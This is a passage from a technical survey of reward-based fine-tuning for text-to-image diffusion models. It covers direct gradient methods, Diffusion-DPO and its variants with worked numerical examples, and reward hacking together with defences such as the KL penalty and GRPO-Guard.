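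Plain gradient ascent maximises the average reward, which is highest when the generator draws only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Adjoint Matching instead aims for the original distribution reweighted by exp(r / β), as in the KL-penalised objective, and gets there by learning a correction to the original generator's steps. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a version that converges up to four times as fast. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward model that takes the compressed image as input, which removes the decoder and the large reward model from the backward pass.

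Direct gradients seem to have lost much of their speed advantage, although the evidence comes from different experiments. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, ReFL and DRaFT-LV used 20 to 30 times less computation than DanceGRPO, which trains on the sampler's individual steps. But *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites reported speedups of up to about 50 times over step-based training for methods that, like DiffusionNFT, learn from re-noised finished images.

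### Feedback without a gradient

A person's choice between two images provides no gradient to follow. An object count provides no useful gradient either, because slightly changing one pixel almost always leaves the count the same and otherwise makes it jump. A closed AI judge returns text, and developers can't differentiate it without its weights, which its owner doesn't share.

Direct methods need a differentiable substitute for each of these. For human choices, the substitute is the reward model, which *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes as an imperfect proxy. VQAScore can also be a substitute when its vision-language model is open, because it uses a probability, which is differentiable, unlike a one-word answer.

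The substitute may reward something different from the original goal. Clark and colleagues replaced detection of an object with the detector's confidence scores, summed over all the boxes it found. With "strawberry" as the target, the generator put more and more strawberries in a bowl of fruit. This reward works for training a generator to include strawberries, but not to draw exactly four.

### Are direct gradients easier to exploit?

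Following the score's gradient directly can produce changes that no person would count as an improvement, because the gradient points towards whatever raises the score fastest. For example, Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shape but acquired cat-like textures. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, found a similar problem when they used PickScore's gradient to steer the sampler. Weak steering changed almost nothing, while strong steering produced visible artefacts.

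A method that raises the score 25 times as fast will also start exploiting the reward's flaws sooner, so a fair test compares methods at the same score. Shen and colleagues' results nearly allow this comparison, because ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised HPSv2.1 to between 0.296 and 0.298. Their overall human ratings were 3.1%, 4.7% and 3.7%, respectively. DanceGRPO, the only one of the three that learns from sampled rewards, had the middle rating and lost the most on GenEval. With about 2,500 ratings per model, DRaFT-LV's drop from 5.3% to 4.7% could easily be due to chance.

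This is one experiment with one reward, and the team used its own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. It supports the view that direct gradients exploit a reward faster, but not that they do more harm for the same gain in score. This is consistent with the theory in *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which shows that many methods of both kinds pursue the same target and differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of improvement and how strongly they push the model at each noise level. Any flaw in the reward is part of that target, whichever of these methods a developer uses.

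Multiplying the LoRA correction BA by a number between 0 and 1 undoes some of the damage by moving the generator partway back to the original. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, this worked better than a KL penalty or stopping training early.

### Leaving the weights alone

A reward model can also improve images without fine-tuning. The simplest way is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues did this with sets of 9, 25 and 64 images, and people preferred the images ImageReward scored highest to random ones 77.1% of the time.

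The table shows what selection can achieve if the scorer makes no mistakes and each image takes 40 denoising steps. The fourth column gives the expected best score, in standard deviations above the average, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Images per request | At least one correct, if 20% are | At least one correct, if 1% are | Expected best score | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0 | 40 |
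| 4 | 59% | 4% | 1.03 | 160 |
| 16 | 97% | 15% | 1.77 | 640 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 47% | 2.34 | 2,560 |

Selection, or keeping the best of n images, works well only when the generator succeeds fairly often. Each fourfold increase in compute also adds less to the score than the one before. But selection makes any particular image at most n times as likely as before, which limits how far it can exploit a faulty reward. Fine-tuning has no such limit.

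Selection needs less compute than fine-tuning at the start, but it adds compute to every request. If one image takes ten seconds to generate on one GPU, choosing the best of 16 adds 150 seconds per request. The added time reaches the 5.3 GPU-hours used to train SRPO after about 130 requests, and the 480 GPU-hours used for DanceGRPO after about 11,500.

Reward-based noise optimisation (ReNO), a method from 2024, searches more deliberately. It keeps the weights fixed and improves the starting noise z by gradient ascent:

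new z = z + step size · ∂r(image made from z)/∂z

ReNO uses generators that make an image in one step, so each gradient passes through the generator only once. DOODL, an earlier method, passes each gradient through every step of a full sampler, which is much slower. In Clark and colleagues' version of DOODL, 20 updates made each image take about 60 times as long as usual, and the user has to repeat the updates for every new prompt. With the same computation, the user could generate about 60 images and pick the best.

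The search also has to keep the noise realistic, because the generator learned to start only from ordinary random noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers, and the length of that vector is nearly always close to √16,384 = 128. Clark and colleagues therefore rescaled the noise after every update.

Ouyang and colleagues keep the generator fixed and train a small second network to guide it. This network takes a noisy image and predicts the average of exp(r / β) over the finished images it could become. The sampler then follows the gradient of the logarithm of that prediction. Because the gradient comes from the second network, the reward doesn't have to be differentiable and can be a count or a closed judge's score. With a one-step generator, they report results comparable to those of fine-tuned models while using at least 60% less computation.

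## How can a model learn from image pairs without a separate score?

Reinforcement learning and direct gradients need something to score each new image, such as a reward model, a judge or an object detector. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only preference pairs. Developers collect people's choices once and then train the generator on them, without using a reward model or generating any images during training. This is possible because the formula for the best generator under a given reward can be rearranged to give the reward under which a given generator would be best.

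### From the objective to a loss on pairs

With p₀ as the reference model, the KL-penalised objective has the solution

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log(p(x) / p₀(x)) + β · log Z

The first term depends on how much likelier the fine-tuned generator is than the reference model to make the image. The second term is a problem, because Z is a sum over every possible image for the prompt and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The winner w and the loser l have the same prompt, so β · log Z appears in both rewards and cancels:

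r(w) − r(l) = β · [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))]

Inserting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted chance of the choice the rater made. The loss is minus the logarithm of that chance:

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−β · [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))]))

The earlier "two green dogs" example provides a check. With β = 1, training raised the share of correct images from 0.20 to 0.53 and cut the share with only one dog from 0.50 to 0.18. The two log-ratios are log(0.53 / 0.20) = 0.97 and log(0.18 / 0.50) = −1.02. Apart from rounding, they differ by 2, which is the gap between the rewards in that example.

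Partway through training, the generator is not yet the best one for the raters' preferences, so Lai and colleagues call β · log(p(x) / p₀(x)) an implicit reward, the reward for which the current generator would be ideal. Training changes the generator until its implicit reward predicts the recorded choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this loses no generality under mild assumptions, because any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to some generator, up to a constant for each prompt.

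Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. As in training a reward model, the update is strongest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. In the DPO experiments, removing this weighting could cause language models to degenerate.

### Replacing likelihoods with denoising errors

An autoregressive image model can use this loss directly, but calculating p(w) and p(l) for a diffusion model takes too much computation. Lai and colleagues add that backpropagating through this calculation can make gradients vanish or explode.

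Wallace and colleagues' 2023 method, Diffusion-DPO, avoids the calculation through four approximations:

1. Whole denoising paths replace finished images, as in DDPO, and the KL penalty applies to those paths, as in DPOK.
2. Random noising replaces the generator's own paths. The dataset contains only finished images, and nobody can easily work out which paths the generator would have taken to reach them. Training simply adds noise to each image, as in pretraining.
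3. One step stands in for all of them. Training picks a single noise level at random and multiplies its contribution by the number of steps, T, which is typically 100 to 1,000. Because the loss curve is convex, this can only overstate the loss on average.
4. One constant replaces a separate weight for each noise level. The theory gives every level its own weight, but the version that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Diffusion-SDPO* has the same constant throughout.

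With these changes, the log-ratios become differences in denoising error. Let e(x) be the squared error of the trained network when it predicts the noise added to image x, and e₀(x) the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The final loss is

Diffusion-DPO loss = log(1 + exp(s · [(e(w) − e₀(w)) − (e(l) − e₀(l))]))

where s combines β, T and the weight. The loss falls when the network gets better at denoising the winner, relative to the reference model, or worse at denoising the loser.

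The second approximation is the least reliable. Random noising matches the generator's own paths only if the generator reverses the noising process perfectly, and fine-tuning can make that reversal less accurate. Lowering the final loss therefore does not necessarily lower the original one.

In return, training takes little compute. Training on one pair at one noise level takes four predictions, two from each network, while Flow-GRPO needs 240 denoising steps just to generate one group of 24 rough images.

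### The SDXL experiment

Wallace and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), one of the strongest open generators in 2023. They fine-tuned the model on the second version of Pick-a-Pic and then compared its images with the original's. For each pair, five people chose which image they preferred overall, which looked better and which matched the prompt better, and the majority decided.

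The fine-tuned model won about 70% of the overall comparisons on PartiPrompts, a set of varied test prompts, and about 65% on the HPSv2 prompts. It also beat the full SDXL system, which passes images through a second network to refine them. These results made Diffusion-DPO the usual baseline for later work, although a win rate against the original SDXL is weak evidence about current generators.

The change is smaller on automatic scores. When Fu and colleagues compared the two models on the HPSv2 prompts, average PickScore was almost the same (22.90 for the original and 22.88 after training), while ImageReward rose from 0.90 to 1.02. The lack of any gain in PickScore is surprising because it was trained on the same kind of data as Diffusion-DPO.

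### How the loss can fall while the winner gets worse

The loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser. Training can widen that gap by reducing the model's error on the winner, but also by increasing its error on both images, with a much larger increase on the loser. The table shows the effect for one pair with s = 50, where the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Loss |
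|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| Both worse, the loser more so | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| Winner better, loser unchanged | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.474 |

In the second row, the winner's error has risen by 0.010 and the loser's by 0.050. The exponent is 50 · (0.010 − 0.050) = −2, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.127. The loss is low even though the network now denoises the winner less accurately than before. In the third row, the network denoises the winner more accurately and the loser no less accurately, but the loss is almost four times as high. To reach a loss of 0.127 by improving on the winner alone, the network would have to cut the winner's error to 0.060.

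A higher error on both images means, roughly, that the generator has become less likely to make either. The lost probability has to go to other images, and the pair contains no information about whether those are good.

Fu and colleagues observed this when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap widened as intended, but the errors on both winners and losers tended to rise. With longer training, HPSv2 and PickScore rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated and developed odd textures.

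Their correction limits how hard each step pushes against the loser. Let g_w be the gradient of the winner's error and g_l the gradient of the loser's. A step of size η that lowers the first error and raises the second, with weight λ on the loser, changes the winner's error by about

−η · (‖g_w‖² − λ · g_w · g_l)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the push against the loser also helps the winner. If they point in similar directions, it hurts the winner, and the step is safe only when

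λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

Suppose g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). Ordinary DPO uses λ = 1, so the winner's error changes by −η · (1 − 2) = η, an increase. The safe limit is λ = 0.5, where the error stays the same. Fu and colleagues multiply this limit by a safety factor, 1 − μ, and cap λ at 1.

Computing these gradients for all the network's weights made training 72% slower. The method therefore uses gradients with respect to the network's predicted noise, which the training step has already computed, so it adds almost no training time. The limit is then approximate and holds only for small steps.

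The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 prompts for this correction and several alternatives.

| Method | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: HPSv2 | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv2 | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.88 | 0.270 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.68 | 0.284 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.274 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
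| Diffusion-DPO with the correction | 21.74 | 0.283 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 0.294 | 1.03 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.64 | 0.277 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| MaPO | 21.24 | 0.276 | 0.33 | 22.93 | 0.293 | 0.97 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the corrected model won 68% of comparisons with plain Diffusion-DPO across five automatic scorers. DSPO, another variant, already gives the winner more weight as training goes on, and adding the correction to it produced a win rate of only 52%, which supports the explanation. The gains on SDXL were smaller. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that both generates and edits images, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.299 to 0.300 with plain DPO and to 0.308 with the correction. The study has no human ratings, so these results show higher automatic scores and steadier training, but not that people prefer the images.

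Supervised fine-tuning also does surprisingly well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, scoring slightly higher than the corrected DPO on HPSv2 and ImageReward. This suggests that much of what the model can learn from these pairs is what better images look like. The correction's setting for Diffusion-DPO on this model, μ = 0.9, is consistent with this, since it leaves the losing image only about a tenth of its usual influence whenever the two gradients are similar. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning made every score worse. Many Pick-a-Pic images come from weaker generators, so even the winners were probably poor examples for SDXL to copy. Comparisons can still be useful because the generator can learn from the difference between two mediocre images without imitating either.

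### Likes, dislikes and no reference model

Diffusion-KTO, another variant of Diffusion-DPO, doesn't need pairs and learns from a single like or dislike for each image. Without a second image, the β · log Z term doesn't cancel, so the method compares each image's log-ratio with a shared reference point. Training moves the log-ratios of liked images above this point and those of disliked images below it. Many products already collect likes and dislikes, but these labels also depend on how strict each user is. Two users may rank a pair of images the same way but label them differently because one is more demanding.

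In Fu and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-KTO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. But its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from the original model's 0.348 to 0.342, while Diffusion-DPO's rose to 0.355.

MaPO removes the reference model. It trains the network to widen the gap between its own errors on the winner and the loser, and gives the winner a fixed extra weight. In the same comparison, this cut training time by about 11% and memory by 6%. On SDXL, MaPO scored slightly above Diffusion-DPO on HPSv2 and below it on ImageReward. Without a reference model, the training loss no longer measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point. This removes a safeguard, although the winner's error can rise even with a reference model, as the worked example shows.

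### Judging steps and regions separately

Diffusion-DPO applies each pair's preference label to every noise level and every part of the images. Suppose two images for "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest" differ mainly in whether the number is legible. That difference covers a small area and forms in the late, low-noise steps, but training also pushes the generator towards the preferred image's background and pose. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem in deciding which steps deserve credit.

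Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO) creates a preference pair at each denoising step. The generator samples several possible next images from one noisy image, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. Because both come from the same noisy image, they differ only in what happened at that step. The drawback is that SPO again needs a separate reward model, which must be trained to score noisy images.

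*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a separate score by taking the extra information from the frozen reference model. It adds identical noise to the winner and the loser and measures the reference model's error at each location in both images. It then takes the absolute difference, so errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.3 whichever image won. Large differences show where the images diverge, and repeating the measurement at four noise levels shows at which steps they do. The human label still determines the direction of training, and these measurements determine how strongly it applies at each location and step.

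Two images for one prompt usually differ almost everywhere, so ToPO also uses the network's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to regions of the image. It gives more weight to regions linked to the words on which the two images differ. In a controlled test, ToPO gave words for the relevant colour, shape or texture 26% to 40% more weight than comparable irrelevant words.

In a blind study with SDXL, people preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63% to 71% of comparisons. Making the weights uniform or shuffling them hurt performance, which suggests that their placement matters. ToPO also adds a second, smaller loss term, so the human win rate reflects the whole method, not just the weights.

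### A few human labels and many synthetic ones

Diffusion-DPO also assumes that every pair has a trustworthy label. Wallace and colleagues had already tried AI labels, but an AI labeller's systematic mistakes become part of the training target. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use a small set of human labels to correct for them. Their loss is

average over all pairs of L(AI label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [L(human label) − L(AI label)]

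where L is the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss with the winner chosen by that label. If the team picks the human-labelled pairs at random, the second term cancels the AI's errors on average, however bad they are.

The main experiment used 5,000 pairs, with 1,250 human labels. Suppose the AI mislabels 20% of all pairs, or 1,000. About 250 of these mistakes fall among the human-labelled pairs. Each correction counts four times because the human-labelled pairs are a quarter of the data, so 250 corrections count as 1,000. The loss is right on average, but estimating the effect of all the mistakes from a few hundred corrections adds noise.

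The table gives PickScores on PartiPrompts after training on these pairs. The synthetic labels come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose choices matched people's on about 80% of pairs.

| Training labels and loss | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

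On this measure, DeDPO matches training on four times as many human labels, while simply mixing in the synthetic labels barely improves the score. With about 1,200 human labels and Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 synthetic pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while DeDPO's stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

DeDPO's result with CLIP's labels on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is hard to explain. Those labels matched human preferences on only about half the pairs, no better than chance, yet DeDPO reached 21.90 with them, almost the same as with Qwen's labels and well above the 21.76 for human labels alone. Some of DeDPO's gain on that model must therefore come from something other than information in the synthetic labels. On SDXL, CLIP's labels added nothing (22.57), as expected.

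Pham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people as the judge. On 200 prompts, it chose the DeDPO version of SDXL about 57% of the time for overall preference and visual appeal, and the version trained entirely on human labels 27% to 31% of the time. PickScore showed no difference between the two models, so a human comparison would be needed to determine which is better.

### Fixed pairs or fresh ones?

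DPO's simplest form uses a fixed set of pairs, which goes out of date as the generator changes. *SAIL* (2026) describes how the generator's images increasingly diverge from those in the pairs. For example, if training makes the images oversaturated, the old pairs may contain nothing that discourages this. The pairs should ideally come from the reference model itself. When they don't, there can be a mismatch from the start, and *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the winners.

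The alternative, online DPO, generates new pairs with the current model and has an automatic judge label them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which is not specific to images, cites several studies in which fresh samples often gave better results than fixed ones, but argues that fixed pairs are still worth studying.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* provides the most direct measurement for images. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 either on fixed human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic or on fresh pairs. To make a fresh pair, the model generated eight images for a prompt, using ten denoising steps for each. Five automatic scorers ranked the images, and those with the best and worst average ranks became the winner and the loser. The table shows win rates over the original model, as judged by each scorer.

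| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| Winners only, fixed | 73.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Winners only, fresh | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% | 50.9% |

Fresh pairs look about ten points better for DPO, but the comparison favours them. The five scorers that judged the results had also labelled the fresh pairs, whereas people had labelled the fixed ones. The fresh pairs also came from the extremes of eight images, so the difference between winner and loser was probably larger than in an ordinary Pick-a-Pic pair. The experiment can't separate the benefit of freshness from these two advantages. (The team's own method, which allows for preferences that run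 in a circle, averaged 78.5% under the same favourable conditions.)

The last two rows are easier to interpret. Training on the winners alone worked well with fixed images but failed with fresh ones, probably because the fresh images, made in ten steps, are poor examples to copy. DPO did well with the same rough images because both images in a pair have the same blur and the loss depends on how they differ.

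Some methods pair existing examples with new output from the current model. For video, *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes a half-online version that compares a human-labelled clip with a new one made for the same prompt. The new clip counts as the loser if people preferred the old one, and as the winner if they rejected it. This makes good use of scarce human labels, but it becomes less reliable as the model improves, because a new clip may be better than an old winner. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) similarly treats expert examples as the images to imitate and the current model's output as the images to move away from. It reports better results than earlier methods in user studies and automatic tests.

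Fresh pairs also bring back the separate score that DPO was meant to avoid, because people can't label new images fast enough to keep up with training. The generator can instead label pairs with its own implicit reward. Pham and colleagues tried this for the synthetic labels in DeDPO, and SDXL reached a PickScore of 22.62, only slightly above the 22.57 from human labels alone and well below the 22.83 with Qwen's labels. They also point out that this approach breaks a condition of their theory, which requires the labeller to learn from different data than the generator does.

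## What goes wrong when a score is pursued too far, and what helps?

Every training score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want from an image. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as the score going up while people judge the images to be worse or find unwanted patterns in them.

At first, the score and independent judgements usually rise together, because the easiest ways to raise the score are mostly real improvements. Later, the judgements level off and then fall while the score keeps rising. The solution to the KL-penalised objective, which reweights each image's probability by exp(reward / β), is enough to produce this pattern.

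Suppose a generator makes three kinds of image for a prompt. Ordinary images (70% of the output) have quality 0 and reward 0. Good images (29.9%) have quality 1 and reward 1. Garish images (0.1%) have quality −2 but reward 3, because the reward model overrates strong colours. The table shows what happens as β falls and fine-tuning favours high-reward images more strongly.

| | Good images | Garish images | Average reward | Average quality |
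|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 53% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.5 | 67% | 12% | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.3 | 27% | 71% | 2.39 | −1.15 |

The garish images that cause the problem made up only one in a thousand images at the start of fine-tuning. A test of the reward model on ordinary image pairs would almost never include one, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that the score is safe to optimise.

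In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty, rewarding it for rendering requested words accurately. Word-rendering accuracy rose from 58% to 94% in 480 steps, while ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.82, HPSv2 from 0.293 to 0.274, and accuracy on GenEval's object prompts from 63% to 52%. The lettering took up more and more of each picture until little of the requested scene was left.

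### An early case: writing the number

Black and colleagues ran into the problem in 2023 when they used DDPO to train a generator to draw a requested number of animals. The reward again came from LLaVA's descriptions of the images. The generator learned to write something like the requested number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas". Apparently the lettering could influence LLaVA's description even when it was misspelled.

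An object detector would have ignored the lettering and counted eight turtles. But even an accurate reward can fail. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, the generator added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which are hard to compress. The reward measured file size correctly but did not account for whether the picture was still worth looking at. Black and colleagues concluded that there was no general-purpose method for preventing such over-optimisation.

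### Different rewards, different damage

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues compared how four rewards go wrong in the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, for about 3,000 steps with each reward: the human preference score HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether images match their prompts, and a mixture of HPS and the detector. They tracked the results with various other scores.

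Each run mainly improved the scores most closely related to its own reward. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while scores for getting the objects right fell. This run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-match model produced simpler scenes with one central object, which are easy to check but less varied and realistic. Training on the mixture was more stable, but the images were still oversaturated because training continued to favour gains in HPS.

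All four rewards also led to structural defects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Results on the team's 202 test pairs help explain why. HPS was right on only 53% of them, and ImageReward on 68% (counting a tie as half a point). Two common quality scores, LAION's aesthetic predictor (42%) and MANIQA (39%), fell below the 43% to 57% that guessing would usually give on 202 pairs, so training on either may encourage defects.

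ArtifactReward, the team's own score for defects, reached 80%. This figure may be too high if the test images overlap with the roughly 200 images the team used to tune the judge's instruction. ArtifactReward's effect on training is a better test. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | Prompt match | Realism | Aesthetics |
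|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Prompt-match model | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt-match model + ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

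Optimizing for HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but usually lowered the aesthetic score somewhat. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected trade-off, since the aesthetic score had partly reflected exaggerated colour.

In the 1-billion-parameter version, however, training with each of the four rewards raised all three WISE measures, and HPS training raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. A weak generator can evidently gain from a flawed reward that harms a stronger one. GPT-4o assigned these scores, and it often disagreed with people on MMRB2's hard pairs, so human ratings would be a useful check.

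### Why images for one prompt become alike

A generator can also lose variety, producing nearly the same image for a prompt regardless of the starting noise. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces this to rewards that score each image separately. Ten copies of a high-scoring image receive as much reward as ten different images with the same score, so nothing in the reward discourages repetition. In the paper's analysis, a generator trained on reward alone ends up producing only one type of image, the one with the highest average score.

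Even if the reward is accurate, a slight preference can lead to a nearly uniform style. Suppose a generator draws a scene equally often in watercolour and in oils, and people prefer the watercolour 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the watercolour's score is 0.1 higher. Under the KL-penalised objective, watercolours then make up 52.5% of the output at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.02.

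Biases in the reward model add to the problem. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for minimalism that produced an oily, over-rendered image. Its remedy, D²-Align, corrects the reward by adding words such as "Realistic" to the prompt. This method is similar to the relative reward in SRPO.

Quality scores can rise even as images become less varied and more distorted. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality did not fall, but the images converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical results. Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of run and found almost the same face for every seed, along with distorted body proportions, yet the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores all rose above the original model's. All three predict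 human preferences, as PickScore does, so they are not very independent checks on it.

To measure variety, researchers generate several images for one prompt and compare their features from a vision model. A simple version is

variety = average over pairs of [1 − cos(features of image i, features of image j)]

If all the images are identical, the average distance between them is 0. In the watercolour example, suppose two images in the same style are 0.1 apart and two in different styles are 0.4 apart. The average is then 0.25 for an even split between styles and 0.104 when 99.3% of the images are watercolours. Zhang and Liu used a similar measure, which fell by a third in their KL-trained model.

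A variety score can mislead, because broken or irrelevant images also differ from one another and so raise it. It is safer to compare only images that match the prompt. Researchers also have to measure variety within each prompt, since a generator that makes the same picture every time it gets a given prompt can still produce a varied collection across thousands of prompts. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse* calls variety considerably harder to evaluate than quality, and introduces a benchmark for it, DivGenBench. Ordinary win rates don't measure variety, because a judge who sees one image from each model can't tell whether the next would look the same. When a generator repeats the same face, the loss of variety can also narrow the range of people it shows.

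### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is the most common defence, and Liu and colleagues tested it by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without it. The table shows the score each run trained on, followed by four automatic scores on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. DeQA measures image quality.

| Reward and penalty | Training task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
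|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Objects, no KL | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Objects, KL | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Lettering, no KL | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Lettering, KL | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, KL | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For objects and lettering, the penalty prevented most of the damage while reducing the trained skill almost not at all. Evidently, the generator could place objects correctly without making worse pictures. Its pictures got worse only because the detector didn't penalize lower image quality. For PickScore, the benefit was in variety, which these four scores don't measure.

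Liu and colleagues claim "very little reward hacking", by which they mean no appreciable loss of quality or diversity. The automatic quality scores support the claim about quality, but the claim about diversity is too strong, since Zhang and Liu later measured a fall in it. Liu and colleagues also report that hacking still occurs for some prompts and that the penalty makes training take longer.

The penalty also restricts good and bad changes alike, as Zhang and Liu's purple bear showed. Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. The right β depends on the task and the reward.

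Early stopping is simpler. Developers save the generator at intervals and keep a version from before quality fell. They need a measure of quality other than the training reward, though this may just be a person looking at the images, as in the DDPO work. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that early stopping leaves the causes of reward hacking in place, and Wang and colleagues add that it can end training before the generator has learned the task. With a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues' generator reached about the same reward as without one and kept its quality, whereas stopping the unpenalised run early would have meant accepting a lower reward.

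### Repairing the limit on each update

Wang and colleagues found that another safeguard, the clipping in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, did not work as intended. Clipping should limit how far training raises the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one for good images, and how far it lowers that ratio for bad ones.

The old weights generated the steps, so on average the steps have a slightly lower log-probability under the new weights. For a step of length h and noise level σ,

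average log-ratio = −(change in the predicted mean)² / (2σ²h)

Suppose the limits on the log-ratio are ±0.0001, its average is −0.0002 and its standard deviation is 0.0001. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, so only about 0.1% of steps from good images reach it. The lower limit is one standard deviation above the average, so training stops pushing on 84% of steps from bad images. In the real Flow-GRPO run, no steps passed the upper limit, so training could keep pushing the generator towards high-scoring images without the intended restraint.

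GRPO-Guard subtracts this average and rescales the ratio, so that one pair of limits works at every noise level. It also evens out the strength of the updates, reducing the difference in gradients between denoising steps from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5. By contrast, the step weighting from TempFlow-GRPO sped up training but led to reward hacking sooner.

The table shows the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the original model set to 1. The two versions in each row reached nearly the same score on the training task.

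| Generator and reward | Standard training | With GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, objects | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, lettering | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
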